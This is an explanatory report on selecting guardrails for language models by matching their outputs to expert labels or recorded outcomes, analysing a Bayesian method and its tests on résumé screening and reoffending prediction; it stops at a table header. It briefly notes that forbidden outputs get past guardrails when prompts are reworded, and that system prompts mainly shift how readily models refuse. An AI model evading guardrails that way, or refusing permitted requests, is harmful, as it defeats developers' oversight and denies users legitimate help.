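# Selecting LLM guardrails by matching their outputs to expert evidence

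## Guardrails, expert evidence and the case for matching them

A guardrail is a component that a developer adds to a language model system to keep its outputs within set limits. Language models produce text by predicting what is likely to follow their input, which does not ensure that a reply will be accurate, fair or within a company's policy. A developer can retrain the model on better data, but retraining is expensive. Guardrails control what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. In AIhub's *Interview with Anindya Das Antar* (2026), the computer scientist recommends them because they cost less.

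Guardrails are easy to write, so a developer often has more candidates than the system can use. One way to choose among them is to collect cases whose right answers are known, from expert judgment or recorded outcomes, and keep the guardrails that bring the system's outputs closest to those answers. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025) turned this idea into a Bayesian method for guardrails written as instructions. Researchers apply a simpler version of the idea when they rank safety software by how closely it agrees with human labels.

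### Kinds of guardrail

Input guardrails screen a user's message before it reaches the model, and output guardrails govern the reply. Writers differ on what counts as an output guardrail. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that sells guardrails, defines one as a filter that runs after the model has finished. If the model answers a prompt with the text y, the user receives y′ = G(y), where the guardrail G passes, alters or withholds the text. Das Antar and colleagues also count text that shapes the reply while the model is writing it. Their wider definition suits developers better, because developers choose between the two kinds for the same job.

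A *guardrail instruction* is a guardrail written as text in the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer places ahead of every user's message. In one instruction from their résumé-rating experiment, Das Antar and colleagues tell the model not to consider the applicant's name, even if the résumé gives it. Such an instruction changes the text from which the model predicts its reply but cannot block anything, so the model may not comply.

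A *safety classifier* is a separate model that labels an input or output as acceptable or not. Qwen Guard, a fairly small model from Alibaba, classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and the developer decides how to handle each class.

A programmed check uses ordinary code instead of a model. It might search for phrases on a banned list or for text in the format of a bank card number. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, lists software packages that wrap around a language model and constrain its output. One of them, Guidance AI, supports regular expressions, which are coded descriptions of text patterns.

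Unlike the other guardrails, programmed checks can be perfect. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can emit any finite string, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. A list of banned phrases meets that condition, but a general rule against false statements, or against programs that do damage when run, does not. The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary use, and an imperfect guardrail may be accurate enough. But a developer who wants to enforce a rule about meaning should expect the guardrail to block some permitted outputs and pass some forbidden ones, and needs a way to count these errors.

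### Why a developer has to choose

One obstacle to switching on every instruction is their number. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gave five models between 10 and 160 simultaneous rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, no model produced a single fully compliant reply. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same pattern with fewer instructions: models follow each one fairly well, but the chance that they follow all of them at once keeps falling as instructions are added. Small failure rates compound. If a model obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it would obey 20 rules together in about 36% of replies and 80 rules in under 2% (own calculation). Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a series of studies that find this decline. A developer with seven instructions is far below 80, so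 for short prompts the more pressing problem is how particular instructions interact.

Guardrails may repeat or contradict one another. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found 4 direct contradictions and 13 places where the prompt restates a constraint in slightly different words. One section tells the agent to always use a to-do list tool, while another forbids the tool during certain tasks. Mason analysed the prompt's wording but did not measure its effect on the agent's behaviour. Developers cannot count on a model to warn them about such conflicts. The six models in *ConInstruct* (2025) were often good at detecting conflicting instructions when asked to look for them, but their replies usually did not mention the conflict.

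An added instruction can also make a model worse at its main task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that formatting rules cut one model's accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 93% to 27%. *The Format Tax* (2026) found a much smaller average drop, from 61.5% when models answered freely to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a structured format. Software that forced the models to keep to the format raised compliance from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy. A check on compliance alone would have recorded a large improvement. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for crediting a model when it meets a constraint but fails the main task.

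That evidence all concerns formatting rules, and safety rules might behave differently. But Das Antar and colleagues saw similar effects with instructions about fairness and expertise. Some instructions that helped alone cancelled each other out when combined, and a few did worse than no guardrail.

If a system blocks a reply whenever any one of several classifiers flags it, adding another classifier can increase the number of blocked replies, including harmless ones, but can't reduce it. Each classifier also adds delay. Classifiers aren't interchangeable, either. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared fourteen and found that the best caught 84% of unsafe prompts and the worst 16%.

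### The selection procedure

Selection by matching takes four steps:

1. Assemble a reference set, that is, a collection of cases with their expert labels or recorded outcomes.
2. Run each candidate guardrail, or combination of guardrails, on every case and collect the outputs. The system with no guardrail should be among the candidates, since it may win.
3. Compute an agreement measure, the formula that turns the comparison between outputs and reference into a score.
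4. Keep the candidate or combination with the best score.

The second step can involve a very large number of combinations. Each guardrail is either on or off, so N guardrails give 2^N combinations, which is 128 for seven guardrails and over a million for twenty. Das Antar and colleagues give each guardrail an activation probability, a number between 0 and 1, and estimate which values produce the closest match. In the interview with AIhub, Das Antar compares the search to mixing paints until they match a reference shade.

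When developers talk about matching outputs to "expert knowledge", they can mean three different things. The most direct is an expert's judgement of a particular case. For the résumé experiment, Das Antar and colleagues used a published collection in which professional evaluators had marked each résumé as high or low quality. The evaluators answered the same question that the developer asks the model, and each label is as good as the evaluator's judgement.

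A recorded outcome comes from events, so no expert has to guess. In their other experiment, the same researchers ask a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and score the predictions against records of what defendants in Broward County, Florida, did over the following two years. But records often hold a proxy outcome, an event that stands in for what one wants to know. Rearrest is an imperfect proxy for reoffending because some people offend and escape arrest, and the police arrest some who have done nothing.

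General research findings are a third source, and they can serve as rules in guardrail instructions. Better applicants may, on average, have slightly more experience and fewer employment gaps, but this finding cannot serve as a label because it does not settle whether any given résumé is good. Das Antar and colleagues wrote findings like this one into guardrail instructions and compared them with the other candidate guardrails. An instruction based on sound research can still perform worse than another candidate in this comparison. Expert knowledge therefore appears in both the instructions being tested and the labels used to test them.

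### Measuring agreement

Suppose experts read 100 replies and judge 40 of them unacceptable, and a system with a guardrail flags 50 of the 100. The example is invented, and the calculations that follow are the report's own.

| | Experts: unacceptable | Experts: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the reply | 32 true positives (TP) | 18 false positives (FP) | 50 |
| System passes the reply | 8 false negatives (FN) | 42 true negatives (TN) | 50 |
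| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

"Positive" means only that the system has given the label of interest. In résumé screening the positive label might be "high quality".

*Recall* is the share of unacceptable replies that the system flags, TP/(TP+FN), here 32/40 = 0.80. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable replies that it flags, FP/(FP+TN), here 18/60 = 0.30. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, TP/(TP+FP), here 32/50 = 0.64. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low. It equals 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN), here 64/90 ≈ 0.71. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so F1 does not count the acceptable replies that the system correctly leaves unflagged.

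None of these rates is enough alone, because a guardrail can achieve perfect recall by blocking everything or a false positive rate of zero by passing everything. Real instructions can push a model towards either extreme. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts and measured two quantities separately. Discriminability, d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate), measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. The criterion measures how readily the model refuses at all. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, while the effects on discriminability were smaller and varied from model to model.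 The three most advanced models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the finding rests mainly on the other ten.

The system in the table has a d′ of about 1.37. An instruction could make it more likely to flag replies while leaving d′ unchanged. If recall then rises to 0.90, the false positive rate must rise to about 0.47. The system catches four more bad replies but blocks ten more good ones, and F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.69. The instruction would look like an improvement if only recall were measured.

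*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, works on output shares: the proportion of all cases that receive each label, regardless of which cases they are. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal. For reference shares P and system shares Q, the formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) ln [P(k)/Q(k)],

with one term for each label k. The experts' shares are 0.4 unacceptable and 0.6 acceptable, and the system's are 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.02. A lower value means a closer match, the reverse of F1.

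### The argument for matching

A developer who deploys the winner is relying on an argument, though few would write it out. The guardrail with the best score is the one to use, provided that:

1. The reference is right: its labels are the answers that the system ought to give.
2. The score is high only when outputs match the reference case by case.
3. The winner's score is not luck.
4. Matching on recorded cases means acting well in use.

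Without the first premise, the procedure may efficiently select for the wrong thing. If the evaluators were careless or prejudiced, the best-scoring guardrail is the one that best reproduces their carelessness or prejudice. Das Antar and colleagues say they assume an accurate reference set and leave its verification outside their study. They add that the method still runs with a biased set, but its results carry the bias. Enforcing a standard faithfully also doesn't show that the standard is sound. Amer and colleagues argue this about rules, which a guardrail can apply without error even if they are a poor account of safety.

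The second premise connects the score to individual decisions. A job applicant or a defendant has an interest in the right answer to their own case, and correct totals don't guarantee that. In the table's example, a system could flag 40 replies, all from the 60 that the experts accepted. Its output shares would equal the experts', so its KL divergence would be zero, a perfect result. Its F1 score would also be zero, the worst possible result, because it would catch none of the unacceptable replies. Das Antar's paint comparison leaves out this possibility, since a shade of paint has no individual cases to get wrong.

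A reference set is a sample, so scores on it depend partly on chance. Even if all 128 combinations of seven instructions were equally good, their scores on a few hundred cases would differ. The developer would pick the combination with the highest score, which would probably overstate how well it does on new cases. The overstatement grows with more candidates or fewer cases. To guard against this, developers usually keep a held-out set of labelled cases that they don't use for selection, only to score the winner.

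The fourth premise is needed because the reference set describes the past. The résumés in the hiring experiment answered advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, and applicants and jobs have changed since. The model may change too, and Das Antar and colleagues warn that guardrails chosen for one model may not suit another. Users also adapt, and a fixed set of cases cannot adapt with them. Amer and colleagues note that forbidden outputs often get through after someone rewords a prompt to evade the guardrail. They also point out that blocking text has consequences, since the text may contain a warning that somebody needed.

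## A Bayesian method for choosing guardrail instructions

Das Antar and colleagues treat the choice of guardrail instructions as a problem of Bayesian inference, because scoring every combination and keeping the best one doesn't show how much each instruction contributed or how firmly the evidence supports it. In Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, the prior, and revises it using data to obtain a posterior. The unknown quantities here are the activation probabilities of the guardrails, written θ. A posterior concentrated near 1 would mean that a guardrail should nearly always be on, and one concentrated near 0 that it should nearly always be off.

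### Inputs

The developer supplies a language model, a reference set and a list of candidate guardrails. Each case in the reference set, such as a résumé, goes into the user message, and the guardrails go into the system prompt. The system prompt may also contain other directions, such as telling the model to act as a résumé evaluator. These other directions stay the same in every query, so that changes in the outputs come from the guardrails.

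In preliminary trials, Das Antar and colleagues noticed that the order of the guardrails in the prompt could change the outputs, but they found no consistent pattern. They shuffle the order so that no guardrail benefits from its position.

The method needs a label for each record, but a language model replies in prose, so the developer writes a rule, such as a keyword search, that converts each reply into "high" or "low". The developer applies the same rule to every record. The method allows more than two labels, but both published experiments use two.

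### Activation probabilities and the prior

Guardrail i is on (gᵢ = 1) with probability θᵢ, its activation probability, and off (gᵢ = 0) otherwise. Sampling each of the seven guardrails independently gives one of 128 possible combinations.

The prior for each θᵢ is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, truncated to the interval from 0 to 1. The mean of 0.5, as for a fair coin, reflects no initial view about whether the guardrail helps. The prior is also fairly flat, with a density at 0 and 1 that is 61% of its peak (own calculation). Das Antar and colleagues repeated the analysis with a uniform prior, a Laplace prior (which has a sharper peak) and a much wider normal prior, and report consistent results.

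### The score

To score a combination, the developer runs the model on every case with those guardrails on, counts the labels, and compares their shares with the shares in the reference set. The score is the reciprocal of the KL divergence:

score(g) = 1 / D(P‖Q_g),

where P stands for the output shares in the reference set and Q_g for the model's output shares under combination g.

This invented example has two guardrails, G1 and G2, and a reference set in which half the cases are "high". The table shows figures calculated for this report.

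| Guardrails on | Outputs that are "high" | KL divergence | Score (1/KL) | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.0872 | 11 | 0.8% |
| G1 | 60% | 0.0204 | 49 | 3.2% |
| G2 | 52% | 0.0008 | 1,249 | 82.8% |
| G1 and G2 | 45% | 0.0050 | 199 | 13.2% |

G1 raises the score from 11 to 49 when it is the only guardrail, but adding it to G2 pushes the model past the target and lowers the score from 1,249 to 199. The two combinations that contain G2 account for 96% of the total score, while the two that contain G1 account for 16%, so the method will choose G2 and reject G1.

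Taking the reciprocal of the divergence causes problems at both extremes. If the guardrails stop the model from ever answering "high", the divergence is infinite and the score is zero, which is harsh but workable. If the model's shares exactly equal the reference shares, the divergence is zero and the score is undefined, a case the printed algorithm does not handle. A programmer would have to add a small constant to the divergence, and the size of that constant would determine how much more a perfect match counts than a near one.

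### Sampling from the posterior

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, and Das Antar and colleagues use 1/KL in place of the likelihood. They draw values from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which walks through possible values of θ and spends more time where the posterior is higher:

1. Draw a starting value for every θᵢ from the prior.
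2. Propose a new set of values, for example by drawing from a normal distribution centred on the current ones.
3. Toss one coin for each guardrail, using the proposed values as the probabilities of heads.
4. Run the resulting combination on all the cases and calculate its score.
5. Multiply the score by the prior density of the proposed values, and divide by the same product for the current values. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed values. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put.
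6. Record the position and return to step 2.

Suppose the chain's current position has G2 on and G1 off. If the next tosses turn both guardrails on, the chain accepts the move with a probability of about 199/1,249, or 16%. If they turn both off, the probability is below 1%. Both figures leave out small differences in the prior. Over many steps, the chain therefore spends more time at values of θ that tend to turn G2 on and G1 off.

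Das Antar and colleagues discard the first 2,500 iterations, because early positions reflect the arbitrary starting point, and keep 10,000. Whether these numbers are enough depends on how far each proposal jumps. Warne, Baker and Simpson (2019), in *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology*, tested the same algorithm on a simple chemical kinetics problem with three step sizes. With moderate steps, the chain settled within about 500 iterations. With small steps, it needed almost 10,000 to recover from a bad starting point. With large steps, it had not settled after 10,000 because it rejected most proposals.

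### Three rules for using the posterior

The posterior describes each guardrail with a distribution, and the developer still has to decide which guardrails to switch on. Das Antar and colleagues propose three rules:

- *Mean cut-off*: calculate the posterior mean of each θᵢ, and switch the guardrail on for every case if the mean exceeds 0.5.
- *Sample cut-off*: for each new case, draw a value of θᵢ for every guardrail from the posterior, and switch on the guardrails whose values exceed 0.5.
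- *Bernoulli toss*: for each new case, draw the values in the same way, then toss a coin for each guardrail with its value as the probability of heads.

The mean cut-off produces one fixed system prompt. Under the sample cut-off and the Bernoulli toss, the prompt varies at random from case to case, so the LLM may receive different instructions for two identical résumés. For example, it may be told to ignore one applicant's name but not the next applicant's.

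### Query costs and the surrogate model

With N guardrails and R records, running every combination on every record takes 2^N × R queries. The résumé experiment had 7 guardrails and 4,870 résumés, which makes 623,360 queries, and an eighth guardrail would double that. Das Antar and colleagues suggest that developers with many guardrails split them into batches, grouping those that have related aims or interact strongly.

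To reduce computation, the researchers also offer a surrogate for the language model. This small neural network predicts which label the language model would give, based on a numerical encoding of the case and a list of which guardrails are on. The developer trains it on the language model's answers instead of the expert labels because it has to imitate the language model, including its mistakes. For the résumé experiment, the researchers queried the language model about 800 résumés under each of the 128 combinations, for a total of 102,400 queries, roughly a sixth of the full number. The chain then runs on the surrogate, which needs very little computation per prediction. Once the posterior is ready, the developer uses the language model itself to label the cases with the selected guardrails.

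Das Antar and colleagues say that a developer with a fast local model can do without the surrogate. Using one carries a risk, because a small error in its estimated share can change the score greatly. When half the reference cases are "high" and the model's share differs from one half by a small gap δ, the score is close to 1/(2δ²), so halving the gap quadruples the score (own calculation). If the surrogate estimates a combination's share at 51% when the language model's real share is 52%, the score will be about 5,000 instead of 1,249. A surrogate that predicts most labels correctly can still be off by a percentage point in total, although errors in opposite directions may cancel. Before relying on the posterior, a developer could run the leading combinations through the language model and check their shares.

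### Advantages over testing guardrails singly

In the example, a developer who tested G1 alone would have kept it, because the model performs better with G1 than with no guardrails. The Bayesian method tosses coins for all the guardrails together, so it evaluates each one alongside many different subsets of the others. G1 loses support because adding it to the best combination makes that combination perform worse.

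Das Antar and colleagues traced such interactions by analysing the instructions first as a full set and then in smaller groups. A single ranking of guardrails would have hidden these interactions.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so unlike methods that steer a model by changing its internal activations, it works with commercial models whose internals the developer can't inspect. Its estimates are also probabilities, so a posterior mean near 0.5 can show that a guardrail makes little difference. A search for the single best combination would only include or exclude that guardrail.

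### Matching shares without matching cases

The score uses only the share of each output in the reference set. In the résumé collection, "high" and "low" labels are equally common, so the judgements on all 4,870 résumés enter the score as a single number, one half. Randomly shuffling the expert labels among the résumés would therefore leave every combination's score unchanged.

Random guessing can even outscore an accurate set of guardrails. Suppose that half of 100 cases are "high", and that with one set of guardrails the model labels 80 cases correctly but labels 60 of the 100 "high". That set scores 49. A coin that lands "high" 51% of the time would label only about 50 cases correctly but score about 5,000 (own calculations). The chain in step 5 would nearly always move from the accurate guardrails to the coin.

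Matching shares can be a sensible strategy when guardrails change how readily a model says "high" but leave its ability to distinguish good résumés from bad ones (its discriminability) about the same. If half the cases are "high" and the two kinds of error arise symmetrically, the model makes the fewest errors when it says "high" half the time. Among guardrails that differ only in how readily they lead the model to say "high", the one that best matches the shares is then also the most accurate. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts shift a model's readiness to refuse more than its discriminability, which gives this defence some support. But an instruction that teaches a model a useful criterion should improve discriminability, and the score would reflect that improvement only if the instruction also changed the shares.

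Das Antar and colleagues compare outputs with individual labels after the posterior is fixed, when they calculate F1 scores for the selected guardrails. These scores can reveal a poor selection, but they don't affect how often the chain samples each guardrail.

### Why 1/KL is not a likelihood

Das Antar and colleagues describe 1/KL as a proxy for a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given particular parameter values. In support, they cite the published version of *Unified Perspective on Probability Divergence via Maximum Likelihood Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Imaizumi and Minami, 2022), which shows that KL divergence equals the maximum value of an expected log-likelihood in the problem of estimating the ratio between two probability densities. That result concerns the divergence, not its reciprocal, so it doesn't show that 1/KL is a likelihood for activation probabilities.

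The standard connection between the two quantities is exponential. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, considers a source that produces each label k with probability Q(k), and asks how probable it is that n independent draws will show the shares P. For large n the answer is roughly

exp(−n · D(P‖Q)).

The number of cases, n, appears in this expression but not in 1/KL. The table below applies both formulas to the four combinations in the example and gives each combination's share of the total weight (own calculations).

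| Guardrails on | 1/KL, any number of cases | Likelihood, 100 cases | Likelihood, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| G1 | 3.2% | 7.8% | about 0 |
| G2 | 82.8% | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| G1 and G2 | 13.2% | 36.5% | 1.4% |

With 100 cases, a source that assigns "high" 45% of the time could easily produce 50 "high" labels, so the likelihood still gives substantial weight to the combination of both guardrails. With 1,000 cases, the same source is much less likely to produce 50% "high" labels, and G2 alone gets nearly all the weight. The 1/KL weights are the same for 100 cases as for 100,000, so they give G2 too much weight when data are scarce and too little when data are plentiful.

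Bayesian statisticians sometimes replace a likelihood with a measure of discrepancy. Warne and colleagues explain that in approximate Bayesian computation, an analyst simulates data from proposed parameter values and keeps the values whose simulated data come close enough to the real data. To simplify the comparison, the analyst may reduce both data sets to a few summary statistics. Warne and colleagues warn that the result may then miss the true posterior, however close the match must be, unless the summaries keep all the information the data hold about the parameters. Output shares omit which label each case received, and this is most of what a developer wants to learn from.

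Replacing 1/KL with the likelihood of the shares would make the weights depend on the amount of data, but they would still be based on totals. A case-by-case likelihood deals with both problems. It is the product, over all cases, of the probability that the model gives the expert's label. In the earlier example, the guardrails lead to the right label in 80 of 100 cases and the coin is right in 50. If the guarded model gives the expert's label with probability 0.8 in each case and the coin does so with probability 0.5, the likelihood favours the guardrails by more than 200 million to one (own calculation), whereas the 1/KL score favours the coin by a hundred to one. The change would need no additional queries, because step 4 already produces a label for every case. The developer would only have to estimate how often each combination reproduces the expert's label.

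*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes another method for selecting prompts, which doesn't use a posterior. The prompts turn a general-purpose language model into a filter that allows or blocks text. A prompt qualifies only if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled data, its risk is no higher than a limit α that the developer sets. This is harder to guarantee with fewer labelled cases, so the amount of evidence affects the decision in a way it can't under 1/KL.

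### What the posterior can express

As printed, the algorithm can produce activation probabilities only in the middle of the range from "never use" to "always use". This conclusion comes from this report's own analysis, which uses a known result about chains with random scores.

The scores are random because they depend on coin tosses, so the same θ can lead to different combinations and different scores on different occasions. Warne and colleagues describe pseudo-marginal methods, a family of algorithms that use a random estimate in place of the likelihood. If the estimate is right on average, and the chain reuses the stored estimate for its current position instead of drawing a new one, the chain still converges to the exact posterior, even when each estimate rests on a single draw. The randomness only slows the convergence. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*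 (2009) treats the chain as moving through pairs, each made up of a parameter value and the random draws that go with it.

For guardrails, each pair consists of the activation probabilities θ and the combination g that the tosses produced. In the long run the chain visits pairs in proportion to

prior(θ) × Π θᵢ^gᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^(1 − gᵢ) × score(g),

where the product runs over the guardrails. The prior treats heads and tails alike, so every combination starts out with the same probability, and the chain visits each combination in proportion to its score. Let w be the share of the total score held by the combinations that contain a particular guardrail. That guardrail is then on in a proportion w of the chain's steps. In the example, w is 0.96 for G2 and 0.16 for G1.

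Given the result of the toss, the distribution of θᵢ is the prior updated by one observation: a head if the guardrail was on, a tail if it was off. Someone who sees an unfamiliar coin land heads once has learned only a little about its bias. With this prior, whose variance after truncation is v ≈ 0.073, one head raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2v ≈ 0.646, and one tail lowers it to 0.354. The posterior mean averages the two possibilities:

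mean of θᵢ ≈ 0.354 + 0.291w.

Since w lies between 0 and 1, the mean must lie between about 0.35 and 0.65. More reference cases may change w, but neither they nor a better guardrail can extend this range. Even a guardrail that held the entire score would have a mean of only 0.646. In the example, the posterior means are about 0.63 for G2 and 0.40 for G1.

The spread of the posterior has a similar limit. When w is 1, the narrowest interval that contains 94% of the posterior runs from about 0.25 to 1, and when w is 0 it runs from 0 to about 0.75. These intervals would be just as wide with a million cases in the reference set, so their width is not a sign that the set is too small.

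The published results match these limits closely. Across their analyses of the two experiments, Das Antar and colleagues report 31 posterior means, all between 0.35 and 0.64. For the guardrails with the highest means, the 94% intervals run from about 0.24 to 1. A mean of 0.64 is therefore close to the maximum, although it looks like moderate support, and corresponds to a w of about 0.98. Readers can convert other means with w = (mean − 0.354)/0.291, which gives a w of about 0.71 for a mean of 0.56.

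The same analysis explains why the choice of prior made so little difference. For any prior that is symmetrical around 0.5 and treats the guardrails independently, the posterior mean exceeds 0.5 exactly when w does. All four priors that Das Antar and colleagues tried are symmetrical around 0.5, so switching between them could widen or narrow the range of the means but could not move a guardrail across the cut-off. The agreement between the priors is therefore not evidence that the data strongly support the selection.

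Because w sums over combinations, the mean cut-off can also miss the best combination. Suppose that guardrails A and B do the same job. Each scores 1,000 alone, the model with no guardrail scores 100, and the two together score 50 because they overcorrect. The combinations that contain A account for 1,050 of the total score of 2,150, slightly less than half, and so do those that contain B. Both means fall just below 0.5, so the mean cut-off rejects both guardrails and leaves the developer with a score of 100. The joint posterior shows a correlation of about −0.25 between the activation probabilities of A and B, but a developer who looks only at the separate means will miss it. For a short list of guardrails, a simpler safeguard is to score all 128 combinations and sort the scores directly. The developer can then calculate w by addition, without running a chain.

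These limits depend on how the software tosses the coins. The printed algorithm tosses once per guardrail in each step and applies the resulting combination to all the cases, but elsewhere in the article Das Antar and colleagues describe a toss for each query to the model. With a separate toss for every case, the outputs would be a blend of several combinations, and the posterior could concentrate near 0 or 1. In the example, leaving G2 on throughout and turning G1 on in 29% of cases would make exactly half the outputs "high", and the score would have no upper limit. The published means and intervals fit a single toss per step much better. However, any code the researchers have released might differ from the printed algorithm, either in how often it tosses or by recalculating the current position's score at every step. The formula for the mean would then not apply.

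If the formula does apply, it affects the two selection rules that involve chance. The next table shows how often each rule would switch on a guardrail that has all the weight, how often it would switch on one that has none, and how often it would use G2 alone in the example (own calculations).

| Rule | On when w = 1 | On when w = 0 | Cases that receive G2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cut-off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
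| Sample cut-off | 73% | 27% | 47% |
| Bernoulli toss | 65% | 35% | 38% |

Under the Bernoulli toss, even a guardrail with the strongest possible evidence against it stays on in more than a third of cases. Das Antar and colleagues drew 1,000 tosses for each guardrail in each analysis, and the proportion of heads ranged from about 33% to 65%, as the formula predicts. In the two-guardrail example, 22% of cases would receive no guardrail, and the overall share of "high" would be about 55%. By the method's own measure, that share scores about 175, compared with 1,249 for using G2 in every case. However, the Bernoulli toss produced the highest F1 score in both of Das Antar and colleagues' experiments.

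## Tests on résumé screening and reoffending prediction

Das Antar and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for both their experiments, on résumé quality and on reoffending. They accessed it through the University of Michigan's own service. Two outside researchers, in computational law and algorithmic accountability, helped choose the data sets and reviewed the first guardrail instructions.

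### The résumé experiment

The reference set holds 4,870 résumés, with high- and low-quality ones equally common in each gender and ethnic group. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o inferred applicants' gender from their names with an F1 score of 0.90 and their ethnicity with 0.98. Three of the seven guardrail instructions therefore matter for fairness: they tell the model to ignore the applicant's name, gender or ethnicity. Three more describe what makes a good résumé. Das Antar and colleagues made the last one deliberately wrong to see whether the method would reject it. This instruction reverses the research findings in G3 and tells the model that better applicants have less experience and more gaps in employment.

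They trained the surrogate on 60% of the 102,400 sampled answers and kept the rest for validation and testing. Its F1 score against GPT-4o's answers was 91% on the test samples.

| Instruction | Posterior mean, all seven tested | Posterior mean in smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| G1: use general criteria such as experience, gaps and skills | 0.37 | 0.54 with G2; 0.38 with G2 and G3 |
| G2: look for specific strengths such as volunteering, languages and honours | 0.36 | 0.58 with G1; 0.36 with G1 and G3 |
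| G3: research findings on better applicants | 0.64 | 0.64 with G1 and G2; 0.64 with G7 |
| G4: ignore the name | 0.41 | 0.52 with G5 and G6 |
| G5: ignore gender | 0.42 | 0.50 with G4 and G6 |
| G6: ignore ethnicity | 0.52 | 0.51 with G4 and G5 |
| G7: the reverse of G3 | 0.35 | 0.36 with G3 |

The mean cut-off keeps G3 and G6. If the formula for converting means into shares of the total score applies, combinations containing G3 account for roughly 98% of the total and those containing G7 for almost none (own calculations).

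G1 and G2 both pass the cut-off when tested as a pair, but both fail when G3 is added. Das Antar and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since G3 overlaps with much of what G1 and G2 cover. A developer who tested only the pair would have kept two instructions that fail when all three are tested together.

Some of their other interpretations have very little evidence behind them. They single out the instruction about names as the strongest of the three counter-bias instructions because its mean was 0.52, against 0.50 and 0.51 for the other two. Even with 1,000 independent draws from the posterior, each mean would have an error of about 0.01 (own calculation), and successive draws from a chain are not independent. In the full analysis, the same instruction scored 0.41 and failed.

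The rejection of G7, seemingly the method's clearest success, is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that GPT-4o labels 52% of the résumés "high", and that a wrong instruction makes it reverse every answer, so that it labels 48% "high". With a target of one half, both percentages have the same KL divergence, so the method would give the reversed model the same score as the original (own analysis). G7 must have failed because it skewed the totals, and a wrong instruction that left them unchanged would have passed.

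### The reoffending experiment

The second reference set comes from criminal records in Broward County for 2013 and 2014, which journalists had collected to study COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants' risk. Das Antar and colleagues cut the set from 7,214 records to 6,172 by removing those with missing outcomes. They then up-sampled it to 7,310 to balance outcomes across gender and ethnicity. Up-sampling usually means repeating records. If that was done here, at least 1,138 of the 7,310 are copies (own calculation), although the researchers describe them all as unique defendants.

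Up-sampling also sets the reoffending rate that the model's predictions are meant to match. If "balanced" means that half the records in each group show reoffending, the method looks for instructions under which GPT-4o predicts reoffending for half of all defendants, regardless of the county's actual rate.

The seven instructions draw on a practitioner's guide to COMPAS and on earlier studies. The researchers included no deliberately wrong instructions because they considered the method to have already passed that test. They trained the surrogate on 153,600 samples, with 1,200 records under each of the 128 combinations of instructions, and it reached an F1 score of 93.4%.

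| Instruction | Posterior mean, all seven tested | Posterior mean in smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| G1: general risk factors (criminal associates, personality, drugs) | 0.56 | 0.56 with G2 to G4 |
| G2: degree of criminal involvement | 0.63 | 0.64 with G1, G3 and G4 |
| G3: criminal personality | 0.37 | 0.37 with G1, G2 and G4 |
| G4: history of violence | 0.64 | 0.64 with G1 to G3 |
| G5: ignore the name | 0.36 | 0.47 with G6 and G7 |
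| G6: ignore gender | 0.36 | 0.42 with G5 and G7 |
| G7: ignore ethnicity and race | 0.36 | 0.49 with G5 and G6 |

The mean cut-off keeps G1, G2 and G4. Converting the means back into shares of the total score suggests that two combinations dominate: G2 with G4, and all three together. Between them, these combinations account for at least 70% of the total, even allowing for rounding in the published means (own calculation).

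Das Antar and colleagues suggest that the method rejected G3 because it overlaps with G1 and G4. Another possible reason is that none of the features they list for each defendant (gender, ethnicity, age, prior convictions, juvenile record and degree of the charge) describes personality. G1 has a similar problem because the list also omits associates and drug use, yet G1 passed. If the list is complete, G1 is unlikely to have helped GPT-4o interpret the records better. It more likely changed how readily the model predicts reoffending, which would improve a score based on output shares.

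The three counter-bias instructions failed in both analyses, though by a much smaller margin when the researchers tested them without the other instructions. Das Antar and colleagues think the counter-bias instructions deprived the model of useful context.

### The F1 scores

The researchers scored GPT-4o's labels under each of the three selection rules, on the same reference sets they had used for selection. They added two baselines, GPT-4o with no guardrail and the "fixed best" combination. For the latter, they tried all 128 combinations and applied the one with the highest F1 score to every record.

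| Selection rule | Résumés, F1 | Reoffending, F1 |
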